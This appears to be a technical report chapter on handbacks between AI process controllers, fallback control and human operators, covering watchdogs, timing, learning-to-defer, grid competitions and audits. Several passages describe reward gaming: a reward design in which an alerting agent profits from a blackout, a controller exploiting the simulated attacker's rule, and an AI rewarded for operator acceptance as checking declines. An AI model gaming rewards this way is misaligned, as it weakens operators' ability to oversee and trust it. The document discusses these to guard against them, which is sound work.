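An AI that flags one doubtful setpoint can stay in control while the operator checks that setpoint. If the AI can no longer run the process safely, it has to return full control to the operator, which is called a handback.

The AI can hand the process back to fallback control or to a person. Fallback control can take over in about a second and needs no briefing, but it is designed mainly for ordinary conditions. A person can work out what has gone wrong but needs several minutes. A plant usually needs both, with fallback control running the process until the operator is ready to make decisions. In advisory mode there is less to transfer, because the AI simply stops recommending setpoints. But an operator who has been accepting every recommendation still needs time to work out what has gone wrong.

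### From trigger to restart

An operator's command, a breached limit, conditions far from the training data, or poor results can trigger a handback. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses poor results as the trigger in a simulation. A cautious baseline controller sets a benchmark score, and the software puts that controller back in charge as soon as the learning controller's running score becomes worse than the benchmark.

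An AI that has crashed or lost its connection can't report the failure, so the plant's own control system needs a watchdog, a timer that expires unless the AI keeps resetting it. For example, the AI might send a number every five seconds, each higher than the last. If the number hasn't changed for 30 seconds, the control system disconnects the AI. Without a watchdog, operators could mistake a lost connection for a steady setpoint, because the feedback controller would keep using the last value it received.

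A watchdog detects when a program stops updating its counter, but it can't detect bad decisions. The program can keep updating the counter while its optimizer recalculates from old data. Engineers can guard against this with a second counter that advances only when the optimizer has read fresh measurements and finished a calculation. If the optimizer runs every five minutes, this second check takes more than five minutes to detect a failure, so it can't replace the faster one.

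The control system then has to keep the process safe during the switch. It can freeze the last setpoint, move to a more cautious one, reduce the feed or shut down. Freezing suits a reactor that is holding steady at 336 K when the network fails, but not one that is already overheating, since the last setpoint may be the cause.

How fallback control takes over depends on what the AI was controlling. An optimizer that writes setpoints leaves the feedback controllers running, so only the source of the setpoints changes. If the AI had set the acetone reactor to 340 K and the fallback setpoint is 336 K, an instant change would cut the heating by 12% of its full range. Lowering the setpoint over about 20 minutes avoids this sudden cut.

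An AI that moves valves directly, like the one at Yokkaichi, leaves the conventional controller idle. When that controller takes over, its own calculation may call for a very different valve position. Bumpless transfer prevents the jump by adjusting the controller's starting point, or bias, to match the current position. McMillan, in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, gives the rule as

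bias = current output − *K* × *e*

where *K* is the controller's gain and *e* its error, as before. Suppose an AI has the acetone reactor's heating at 62%, the temperature is 338 K and the fallback setpoint is 336 K. The error is −2 K and the gain is 3% per kelvin, so the bias has to be 62 + 6 = 68%. The controller's first output is then 68 − 6 = 62%, the same as before. From there it lowers the heating gradually until the temperature comes down. A controller that started from a normal heating level of 50% would have jumped to 44%.

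A standby controller can make this adjustment continuously by tracking the output of whichever controller is active, as MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer with a Two-Degree-of-Freedom PID Controller* demonstrates. The course notes *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* explain that the standby controller should track the value actually applied to the process, because the calculated value can differ if equipment has reached a physical limit or been adjusted by hand.

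Many plants also reset the setpoint to the current measurement at transfer. McMillan considers a smooth output essential for every control loop but treats this reset as optional. In a handback, the reset could be harmful. If a reactor had drifted up to 170 °C, its new setpoint would be 170 °C, and the controller would hold it there instead of cooling it.

Because a smooth transfer leaves no visible jump in the trends, the notice to the operator has to be obvious. It should give the reason for the handback, what now controls each part of the process, and how long the operator has to act. The system should send it as soon as the handback is triggered, so the operator can start reading while the controllers switch.

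Fallback control should keep running the process until someone confirms that they have taken over. Pressing a button is weak confirmation, and participants in the formaldehyde experiment often forgot to do it. Having the operator enter the critical reading and the action they intend to take is a better test. If nobody responds in time, the system can call a second person and move the process to a safer state.

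Before anyone switches the AI back on, staff should know why it stopped controlling the process, and the process should have been steady for a set period. The AI could also run for a while in "shadow mode", which *LC-Opt* (2025) recommends for new data-centre cooling controllers. The AI calculates actions from live data, but the system only logs them for comparison with the existing controller. *LC-Opt* then recommends giving the AI limited, supervised control of a non-critical part of the system, which would also be a sensible way to restart.

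### How early a handback must begin

Suppose a reactor is heating up by 1.5 °C a minute towards a limit of 185 °C. The operator needs 1 minute to notice the handback, 6 to diagnose the problem and 2 to act, and the process needs another 4 to respond. The latest safe starting point is

limit − rate of rise × total time = 185 − 1.5 × 13 = 165.5 °C

At 170 °C, the reactor is 10 minutes from its limit, but the operator's correction needs 13 minutes to take effect, so the AI or fallback control has to slow the rise first. If its cooling also takes 4 minutes to work, the reactor will have reached 176 °C, 9 degrees below the limit. The operator's correction will still be 9 minutes from taking effect, so the cooling has to reduce the rise to 1 °C a minute or less. Above 179 °C, a correction that takes 4 minutes to work can't keep the reactor from reaching the limit.

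Small delays shift the starting point considerably:

| Situation | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 13 min | 165.5 °C |
| The operator takes 5 minutes to notice, not 1 | 17 min | 159.5 °C |
| The AI checks every five minutes and has just missed the rise | 18 min | 158 °C |
| Diagnosis takes 15 minutes, not 6 | 22 min | 152 °C |

Even these figures are optimistic. Reactions that release heat usually speed up as they get hotter, so a straight-line projection overestimates the time left. And if 6 minutes is the average time for a diagnosis, many operators will need longer than the budget allows.

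### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) noted in *Ironies of Automation* that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They built up a mental picture that included predictions and plans as well as current readings. An operator who has only been watching automation lacks much of this picture. If the system suddenly hands back control, the operator has to act on minimal information until there is time to check and think.

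Such an operator also lacks practice. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators did this smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made the process swing above and below its target. The sense of when and how much to adjust fades without use, so a former expert may perform like a beginner when taking over, and then can't easily tell whether a swing comes from the original fault or from their own correction. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, and she argues that people develop it only by using it and seeing the results.

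Automation leaves operators with a harder job and less preparation for it. A handback usually happens because something is wrong, so the person taking over needs more skill than usual. Closer monitoring isn't a realistic solution, because even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Keeping a log doesn't solve this either, because operators can write down numbers without taking them in.

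Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown when shutting down is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. In slower failures, operators can "buy time" with a few thoroughly practised actions. Fallback control buys time by slowing the reactor's rise.

### Evidence on takeovers and lost skill

The formaldehyde experiment offers a rough check on the time budget because its pressure fault required participants to take over control. Without the AI assistant, they reached the correct setting in just under 6 minutes on average, within the 9 minutes budgeted for noticing, diagnosing and acting. In the temperature fault, they took 13 minutes without the assistant and 11 with it, so a reactor with this time budget would often have reached its limit.

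Professional operators at Forsmark needed 22 minutes, which is much closer to Bainbridge's estimate. But this is a single event, and the operators had also lost readings from the reactor, so the delay can't be attributed to automation having left them out of touch with the plant.

The meta-analysis of 18 experiments provides better evidence for that effect. People generally performed worse by hand after the automation failed if it had been doing more of the work. Experiments are usually too short for established skills to fade, so this result supports Bainbridge's point that operators lack a current picture of the process more than her point that they lose practice.

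The evidence for lost practice is weaker. In Manzey's first experiment, two hours with an aid caused at most a slight loss of manual skill. *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems* (Andersson, 2010) studied an automatic turbine system at Swedish nuclear plants through interviews and visits to simulator training and ordinary shifts. Andersson attributes operators' loss of skill to too little practice in training and in live operation. This is useful evidence from professionals, but he did not measure how well they ran a turbine by hand before and after years of automatic operation.

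AI control creates the conditions for such a loss. Turbomachinery Magazine (2025) reports a "major decrease" in manual intervention by operators at the Fadhili gas plant after AI agents were introduced. This benefits the process but gives operators less practice. There seem to be no published measurements of how operators' manual skills change over years of AI control in a process plant, so an engineer preparing a time budget has no reliable figure for how much slower operators will become.

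### The commercial cooling trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) clearly describes how an AI took and gave up control. DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane tested the AI on the cooling plants of a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, homes and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. The fallback was Trane's rule-based controller, which the companies had tuned beforehand.

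The rule-based controller ran each site by default. The AI could send recommendations, but the building system ignored them until an operator flipped a switch. After that, there were three ways for the AI to lose control:

- It violated a constraint by more than the tolerated amount.
- It failed to produce an action, because of a software bug or conflicting constraints.
- DeepMind's team or Trane switched it off because they were uncomfortable with its recommendations.

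The first two exits were automatic. After a manual exit, Trane had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume. Luo and colleagues don't make clear whether this rule also applied to automatic exits.

The second kind of exit was more likely when the AI was uncertain, meaning that its ten neural networks disagreed. Before accepting an action, the AI added the spread of the networks' predictions to their average. If water had to stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C), an average prediction of 44.6 °F would pass with a spread of 0.3 °F but fail with a spread of 0.6 °F. There could be 100,000 candidate actions, and if all of them failed, the AI returned control to the rules.

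The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on predicted readings. These sometimes contradicted each other, so no action was allowed and the AI handed back control for a reason unrelated to danger. The facility managers had never needed to state their constraints so precisely, and the team had to work with Trane to fix the conflicts. A handback notice should distinguish "no safe action exists" from "the rules contradict each other", because the first requires action on the plant and the second requires a correction to the software.

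Luo and colleagues alternated the AI and the rule-based controller daily for three months at each site to compare them fairly. The AI used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building, while keeping within the constraints at a similar rate. These planned transfers between automatic controllers show that such switching is practical, but not how well a person would take over in an emergency. Luo and colleagues do not report how often the AI left control unexpectedly or how quickly anyone noticed.

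### What followed the trials

Published evidence of lasting use is still limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the trials as two field experiments, not a broad rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has lagged behind the algorithms.

The most substantial later test took place in a commercial data centre in China. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 2,000 hours of direct control in two server rooms, with energy savings of 14–21% and no safety violations. The data centre at first let the AI control only four air-cooling units in each room, while conventional controllers ran the others. It later allowed six, then all 10 or 11. In tests of full control, the temperature and pumping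 of the incoming chilled water stayed stable after the AI took over, which suggests that the transfer did not disturb the equipment upstream.

Zhan and colleagues trained the AI to avoid high temperatures by penalising them, but acknowledge that this may not ensure safety under some special conditions. Their system also smooths control by averaging each command with the previous four. With a command every five minutes, a sudden change in the AI's output takes 20 minutes to reach the equipment in full. This suits routine cooling, but an emergency correction or handback would need to bypass the averaging.

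Companies have continued to develop similar products. In January 2025, Trane Technologies completed its purchase of BrainBox AI, which makes autonomous building controls. Trane already offered a product that combined the two companies' systems. The former head of DeepMind's energy team co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for data-centre cooling. None of this shows how well operators take over from such systems.

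### How handbacks fail

A handback can come too late because the AI's corrections have masked the problem. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects until it can no longer compensate. For example, as deposits build up in a reactor's cooling system, an AI might open the cooling valve from 50% to 95% while the temperature stays at 160 °C. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to climb and the AI can't increase the cooling to slow it. A trigger based on temperature would not activate until then, but one based on valve position could begin the handback much earlier.

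In a milder case from the commercial trials, one chiller's own thermometer read about 2 °F higher than the main one, and the AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F to get water at 45 °F. This saved energy, but the setpoint now included a correction that nobody had entered. If fallback control kept that setpoint and a technician then recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the water would warm to 47 °F, above its limit. The handback notice should list any unusual offsets like this.

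Control can also switch back and forth if the AI resumes as soon as the trigger clears. The AI might hand the reactor back to the operator at 165.5 °C, resume control when it cools to 165 °C, and immediately heat it up again. A gap between the handback and restart thresholds prevents this. For instance, the plant could require 30 minutes below 160 °C before a restart. The trials suggest that some processes need longer. Luo and colleagues discarded two hours of data after each transfer because the previous controller's effects could linger, and individual chillers could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. After a second handback in one shift, an engineer should probably investigate before anyone restarts the AI.

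If authority is unclear, people may hesitate to take over or assume that someone else has. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI lost only a little time, but with 13 minutes available even a short call matters. The trials sensibly allowed either organisation to stop the AI but only Trane to restart it after a manual stop. Partial control needs particular care. When an AI runs four cooling units and conventional controllers run seven, the screen has to show who or what controls each unit.

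Handback is most difficult during an alarm flood, when one fault sets off many alarms within minutes. The operator may then take minutes longer to see the handback notice among them. Bainbridge recommended software that analyses alarms and warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse the operator. The handback notice should have its own place on the screen and its own sound, and the system could group alarms with a common cause beneath it. Where fallback control can hold the process, the system should keep it running until the flood subsides, so that the operator doesn't have another task.

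### When the AI takes over from the operator

Control can also pass the other way, from an overloaded operator to the AI. In *Adaptive Automation*, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed systems that change how much they automate in response to conditions such as high workload or poor performance. They found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and helped operators understand what the automation was doing. Limited evidence suggested that it also helped operators recognise and recover from automation failures. The systems worked better when they followed the same etiquette as human crew members, for instance in how they interrupted.

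Extra help can also make an operator's job harder. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance worsened overall performance because the operator still made the decisions and then had to check the computer too. An AI reduces workload only if the operator can stop thinking about the part it has taken over. In the acetone plant, it could maintain a routine tank level while the operator deals with the reactor. The AI should offer to take over a task and wait for the operator to accept with a single action, so that the operator and the AI never adjust the same valve without knowing it.

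Automatic takeover by the AI is riskier because operators tend to be overloaded when the plant is behaving abnormally, which is when a learned model is least reliable. It would also bypass the rule in the commercial trials that the AI could take control only after an operator flipped a switch.

Combining the two kinds of transfer could create a loop. The AI becomes uncertain and hands the reactor back, the extra work overloads the operator, and the overload trigger returns the reactor to the same uncertain AI. To prevent this, an AI that has handed back control because of uncertainty should not regain it until someone has dealt with the cause, however busy the operator is. If the operator can't cope, fallback control or a colleague has to take over, or the reactor has to go through an orderly shutdown.

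## Training the AI and the operators for uncertainty and handback

An AI that measures its uncertainty well may still never ask for help, because its training may have rewarded it only for acting. Engineers can change this by putting a price on each outcome. Suppose a right action earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and deferring costs *d*. Here it is the AI that defers, by leaving the decision to an operator. If the action has a chance *p* of being right, acting earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average and deferring earns −*d*. The AI should therefore act only when

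*p* > (*c* − *d*) ÷ (1 + *c*)

With *c* = 19, the AI needs to be more than 95% sure if deferring has no penalty, and more than 90% sure if deferring loses 1 point.

### Setting the costs

Badly chosen penalties can make an AI defer constantly or never. If engineers penalise deferring by 19 points, the same as a wrong action, the confidence threshold falls to zero and the AI never defers. The same happens if they forget to penalise wrong actions. If they raise the penalty for wrong actions to 999 points and leave deferring unpenalised, the AI defers whenever it is less than 99.9% sure. An optimizer that is right 98% of the time might then pass nearly every decision to the operator.

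A sensible cost for deferring depends on how good the operator's decision would be. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the general condition: consulting an expert pays when the expected reduction in error is worth more than the fee. If the operator is right with probability *q* and each interruption costs *t* points, the AI should act when

*p* > *q* − *t* ÷ (1 + *c*)

If the operator is right 95% of the time and each interruption carries a 1-point penalty, the threshold is 90%, as before. If the operator no longer knows the process well and is right only 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 75%. The lower threshold is correct for a single decision but harmful over months, because the AI consults the operator less often and the operator gets even less practice. The plant needs to retrain the operator as well as adjust the threshold.

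The formula also fails if the AI's estimate of *p* is wrong. Suppose *c* = 19 and *d* = 1, and the AI estimates a 97% chance of being right when the real chance is 80%. It acts and loses 3 points on average, when deferring would have lost only 1. Too much caution does less harm. If the AI estimates 85% when the real chance is 97%, it defers and loses 1 point, when acting would have gained 0.4 on average.

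### Learning when to ask

Engineers can let the AI learn the threshold from examples, a method called learning to defer. Each example includes a past situation, the AI's answer, an expert's answer and the correct answer. The AI learns most from examples in which only it or only the expert was right. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the founding work trained the predictor and the deferral rule together, while later methods keep a finished model unchanged and learn only when to overrule it. The later approach suits a plant that buys its optimizer from a vendor and cannot retrain it.

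Deferral is harder for a system that keeps learning while it runs. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* points out that such a system finds out what the expert would have said only when it defers. It may therefore never discover that the operator would have corrected a decision it made alone. The penalty for deferring, *d*, also changes, because experts can handle only a limited number of requests. In a control room, *d* would be low on a quiet night and high during an alarm flood. A higher *d* makes the AI more likely to act alone, so engineers should add fallback control as a third option with its own penalty.

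*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends the method to also choose what extra information the expert receives. An expert who would do worse unaided can become the best choice if the information improves the answer enough to justify obtaining it. At the acetone plant, the AI might ask the shift operator and order a laboratory sample to help them, instead of waking a process engineer.

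Learning-to-defer methods usually treat each decision separately, but a handback affects everything that follows. Reinforcement learning can account for this if asking for help is one of the available actions. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) uses this design for an exploring robot, which at each step either carries on or requests assistance. The decision depends on the robot's own condition, its surroundings, whether help is likely to improve progress, and how expert the human is. The robot has to infer the last two. Training rewards the whole episode, so a request that takes time now can still be worthwhile if it prevents trouble later. An AI running a reactor could learn in the same way to hand back control while the operator still has time to diagnose the fault.

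### Simulated faults

An AI cannot be left to learn about sensor failures by trial and error on a live reactor, so this training needs a simulator. There, engineers can make a thermometer drift by 4 K, freeze a flow meter, block part of the vent or age the catalyst beyond anything in the plant's records. Because they know the true state of the simulated plant, they can score whether the AI was right to defer even when every displayed reading looked normal.

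Training needs to emphasise rare faults. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) notes that standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward and gives no hard guarantee against catastrophic actions under rare disturbances. If a fault occurs in one simulated run in 1,000 and ignoring it loses 100 points in that run, the average falls by only 0.1 points. Training on many more faults corrects this but makes the AI overestimate how often they occur. If half the training runs contain a fault and only 1% of real days do, engineers have to recalibrate the AI's probabilities before using them in the threshold. They also need checks that block dangerous commands while the plant is running.

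### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Language models often learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that this encourages guessing, since a guess can raise the reward but never lower it. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) adds that such training can be expected to produce overconfidence, because it rewards only accuracy.

A better reward asks the model for a confidence figure and penalises it for being far off. One version subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence *s* and the result *r*, where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

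reward = *r* − (*s* − *r*)²

If a diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right, the model earns an average reward of 0.49 for stating 70% confidence and 0.41 for stating 99%. Under a reward for correctness alone, it would earn 0.70 either way, so nothing would discourage the exaggeration. The correctness term is still needed because, without it, the model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

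*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward and also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning. The method needs cases with known outcomes, but plant data include only the outcome of the setpoint that was used. *Narrow Decision Models* considers reinforcement learning the right tool for that situation. Where the right answer is known, as in a simulator, scoring the model's probabilities directly gives the same result with less random noise. Either way, the model learns to be calibrated on the kinds of cases in its training, which is another reason to include unfamiliar faults.

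### A competition in warning the operator

The electricity industry has tested these incentives in public competitions. RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, organises the "Learning to run a power network" competitions, in which AI agents control a simulated grid. When a line stays overloaded, it disconnects, its power shifts to other lines, and the failures can spread until the grid blacks out. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes an edition in which agents also had to warn an operator before they failed.

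The operator was a number called the attention budget. Each alarm used up 1 unit. The budget refilled at 1.5 units a day to a maximum of 3, and an agent with less than 1 unit could not raise an alarm. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, to leave a person time to study the problem without being too vague to help. It also had to name one of three areas of the grid. For each simulated week, the agent received:

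- 100 points if there was no blackout
- up to 100 points if a valid alarm preceded the blackout, with full marks for 35 minutes' notice and the right area, and a third off for the wrong area
- −200 points if there was a blackout without a valid alarm

This alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest. Software opponents disconnected lines at random, about once a day, so that agents couldn't learn when to expect a disconnection.

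The competition had 100 participants. The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 test weeks without a blackout. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. The alarms for the other seven blackouts were not valid. Six came only 10 minutes ahead, often after the loss of a high-voltage line. The seventh came 75 minutes ahead, and the agent then ran out of budget.

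The agents were worse at locating the problem. Only one of the nine valid alarms appears to have identified the right area. This count is an inference from the published scores, which fit a slightly different timing formula from the one in the paper.

The winner did better partly because it raised fewer alarms, averaging 0.63 a day compared with 0.78 for the runner-up. It searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none would clear the overload. It had too little budget for an alarm 1.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the runner-up.

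Marot and colleagues also tested a simple alarm rule with two other agents, one that did nothing and an expert agent that tried to fix problems. Neither agent completed any of 24 month-long runs. The rule, which raised an alarm when a line was out and another was overloaded, gave a valid warning in 14 runs with the do-nothing agent but only 10 with the expert agent. When the rule also simulated the loss of further lines, the figures rose to 21 and 13. The expert agent solved the easy problems itself, so its remaining failures were harder to foresee. A plant that upgrades its optimizer should therefore retest its uncertainty flags, because flags that worked for the old version may miss the new one's mistakes.

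The competition shows that agents can learn to ration warnings, but no human operator took part, so it did not test whether people would respond well to them. The scoring was also lenient about false alarms, because an agent that avoided a blackout received 100 points however many alarms it had raised. Unnecessary alarms only used up its budget.

### Later competitions

In 2023, agents had to raise alerts about lines whose loss within the next hour they might not be able to handle. The simulator came with a ready-made training reward, which RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* sets out. After the loss of a line, the agent's points depend on whether the grid survives the next hour:

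| | Grid survives | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Alert beforehand | −1 | +2 |
| No alert | +1 | −10 |

If *f* is the chance of a blackout, the agent's average reward is 3*f* − 1 for an alert and 1 − 11*f* for silence, so an alert is the better choice when *f* exceeds 1 in 7, or about 14%. Under the table's rewards, however, an agent that has raised an alert earns more from a blackout than from keeping the grid running, so designers must add a much larger reward for avoiding blackouts. The 2021 rules did not have this flaw, because a blackout could never earn more than survival, and Marot and colleagues saw no sign that the leading agents had failed on purpose.

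Alerts counted for 25% of the 2023 score, operating the grid for 60% and using renewable energy for 15%, according to code that RTE (2023) published. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) reports that the company beat its nearest rival by 64.96 to 64.11, with an alert score of 61 against 49. Without alerts, the rival would have led by about 69 to 66. The ranking is uncertain, however, because *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) places Artelys second.

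Artelys also had to run its agent on a more realistic simulator than the one used for training. The agent's score fell from 66.2 to 61.7, then rose to 63.3 after retraining. These scores excluded the alerts, so they don't show whether the agent could still predict its own failures in unfamiliar conditions.

The 2026 challenge dropped the incentive to warn. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) report that the score was based 80% on operating cost and 20% on renewable energy. Their controller, which uses optimization and simulation without a learned decision rule, completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios. It did so partly by keeping one vulnerable line disconnected in each region, because the software opponent cancelled an attack if one of the region's vulnerable lines was already out of service. Over 764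 test runs, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed runs from 679 to 706. Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose this and warn that a more flexible attacker could exploit the resulting loss of spare capacity.

The AI could learn the same kind of shortcut from simulated sensor faults. If the main thermometer is the only sensor that fails in a plant's simulator, the AI can score well by discounting that thermometer's readings, without learning to compare instruments. Engineers should vary which sensors fail, when and how, and reserve some kinds of fault for testing.

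Research on warnings has continued outside the competitions. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna and Hassouna (2024) sorted grid agents' failures into five groups and trained a separate model to predict them with 82% accuracy. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) lists failure prediction and uncertainty estimates among the alarm functions of a new assistant for grid operators. *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* (Jones, 2026) reports that the assistant was released as open-source software in June 2026 and that one of its intended uses is to alert the operator when limited data prevent full autonomy. Neither account includes results from operators using it.

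### Acceptance as a training signal

Operators' decisions to accept or reject setpoints are useful as training data only if the operators check the recommendations. Suppose an optimizer makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and two operators each accept 99% of the right ones. The operator who checks accepts 20% of the wrong ones, compared with 95% for the operator who defers.

| | Operator who checks | Operator who defers |
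|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 970 of 980 | 970 of 980 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 4 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| Share of rejected recommendations that were wrong | 62% | 9% |

A rejection from the first operator is good evidence of a mistake, while one from the second mostly reflects chance or mood. The second operator's acceptances provide almost no information either, because 1.9% of the recommendations they accept are wrong, compared with 2% of all recommendations. Yet the acceptance rate has gone up, so an AI trained to maximise it would receive a higher reward as oversight got worse.

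Such training can also make the advice worse. It favours whatever operators accept without checking, which might be small steps, confident wording or recommendations that arrive at busy times. If engineers treat acceptance as proof of accuracy, the AI's estimate of *p* rises too. The AI then raises fewer flags, and operators have even less reason to check.

Measured results are a better signal. Engineers can compare the forecast temperature with an independent thermometer, or the predicted steam saving with the meter reading. These measurements don't show what a rejected setpoint would have done, so a simulation or a later expert review has to estimate that. If engineers want to use the operator's judgement as training data, they should record the operator's choice before the AI's answer appears. Otherwise the operator may repeat the AI's recommendation, and the AI would then be learning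 from its own output.

### Practice with an aid that fails

Operators need training for the AI's failures as well. Bahner and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, using the same life-support simulation as Manzey's team. The students spent one four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they practised with a scripted aid that announced each fault, diagnosed it and listed the repair steps.

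All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, it failed to announce two of the ten practice faults. They had to record every fault they noticed, and feedback after each 20-minute unit showed them which ones they had missed. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout practice.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the 10th and 13th, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

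| | Had experienced missed alarms | Had only heard a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was showing | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 18% | 22% |

Practice with missed alarms made a large difference the first time the aid failed to give an alarm. By the second time, the group that had only been warned had nearly caught up, apparently because they had learned more from one real failure than from the warning. Operators can therefore learn that first lesson in a simulator course, where a missed alarm does no damage.

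The practice did not protect students against the wrong diagnosis. 74% of them followed the diagnosis, with almost equal numbers in the two groups. For the first nine faults, those who followed it had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who caught the error. About a fifth of those who followed it had opened everything they needed to see that it was wrong.

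An earlier experiment by the same group found the reverse pattern. Students who received wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate commission errors. The students seem to have learned to distrust only the function that had failed. That is sensible when only one function is unreliable, but practice with one kind of failure leaves people unprepared for another.

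Both experiments used small groups of students, and the missed-alarm test took place on the same day as the practice with the aid. The experiments don't show how long the benefit lasts, so plants will have to find out how often operators need a refresher.

### What a simulator course should include

A course should cover each way in which operators rely on the AI. For the acetone reactor, that could mean these exercises:

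| Exercise | What the operator sees | What to practise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation | The optimizer proposes 340 K, but the second thermometer reads 4 K higher than the first | Rejecting the setpoint and finding out which thermometer is right |
| Missing warning | Pressure creeps up with no flag or alarm | Spotting the trend during routine monitoring |
| Wrong diagnosis | The AI blames the pressure sensor when the vent is partly blocked | Checking the vent before accepting the explanation |
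| Frozen optimizer | The setpoint stays the same although the feed has changed | Checking the time of the last calculation and switching to fallback control |
| Late handback | The AI returns control with the heating valve jammed and ten minutes left before a trip | Slowing the rise first, then diagnosing the fault |
| Surprising but sound advice | An unusual setpoint that every independent reading supports | Accepting it after a check |

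The last exercise is there because a course made up only of failures would teach operators to reject everything. For the same reason, instructors should tell operators how often the real system fails. Bahner's aid missed one practice fault in five, and an operator who expected that rate from a good optimizer would waste a lot of effort.

The late handback also lets operators practice running the process by hand, a skill that fades with disuse. It should sometimes happen during an alarm flood or with an incomplete notice, since a handback is easiest when alarms are few and the notice is complete.

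Instructors need to tell trainees afterwards about every failure they missed, as Bahner's team did, because otherwise a trainee who overlooks a fault thinks nothing went wrong. They should also ask trainees what each reading meant, because a trainee can open the right display without registering what it shows.

Engineers can build new exercises for operators from the AI's failures in simulator runs. They could group the failures by type, as Lehna and Hassouna did for grid agents, and give operators at least one from each group. They should repeat this whenever they retrain the AI, because the new version will fail in different ways. They can then plant errors during normal operation to test whether the training carries over to the control room.

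## Auditing oversight and meeting legal requirements

An audit of oversight has to determine whether operators would stop a bad setpoint, whether the AI's uncertainty flags are accurate, and whether people can take over in time. Ordinary plant records are not enough because they show which recommendations operators accepted but not which were wrong, and real handbacks of control to operators may be too rare to learn from.

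### Operators' decisions

An auditor has to split the acceptance rate by whether the recommendation was right, because the overall rate also depends on the optimizer's accuracy. Suppose an optimizer makes 1,000 recommendations a quarter and operators always accept 98% of the right ones:

| | Wrong recommendations | Share of them rejected | Overall acceptance rate | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
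| First quarter | 50 | 80% | 94.1% | 10 |
| Later, if the optimizer improves | 10 | 80% | 97.2% | 2 |
| Later, if operators stop checking | 50 | 18% | 97.2% | 41 |

The acceptance rate rises by the same amount whether the plant has become safer or more dangerous.

To separate the two cases, an expert has to review a sample of past recommendations, including accepted ones. The expert should judge what the right setpoint was before seeing the AI's recommendation or the operator's decision. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain only about two errors, so the auditor can sample more heavily from risky periods, such as the days after a catalyst change, and weight the results to correct for this. Seeded errors supply more cases and give a direct estimate of the catch rate.

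Decision times help mainly at the extremes. An operator who accepts a recommendation within two seconds has not read two instruments, but a five-minute delay doesn't show that the operator checked anything, since they may have been on the phone. Comparing the time spent on wrong and right recommendations is more informative, because an operator who notices a contradiction usually slows down.

Records of opened displays show what an operator could have seen, but some of Manzey's participants looked at the evidence and still made errors. The number of clicks is also ambiguous, because *Managing the unexpected* treats opening extra plant displays as a possible sign of good awareness and extra procedures as a possible sign of poor awareness. After a seeded error, the auditor can also ask the operator what the key reading was and what it meant.

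Operators' opinions of the advice are a poor measure of its accuracy. In *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*, Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues (2025) describe a planned assistant for a control room at the CERN physics laboratory. They plan to calculate its accuracy from operators' ratings of each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. An operator who defers would rate wrong advice as correct, so the score could rise as checking declined. They also hope to see fewer manual interventions per shift, which deference could also produce. Their plan to compare operators' commands with the recommendations would be more useful to an auditor.

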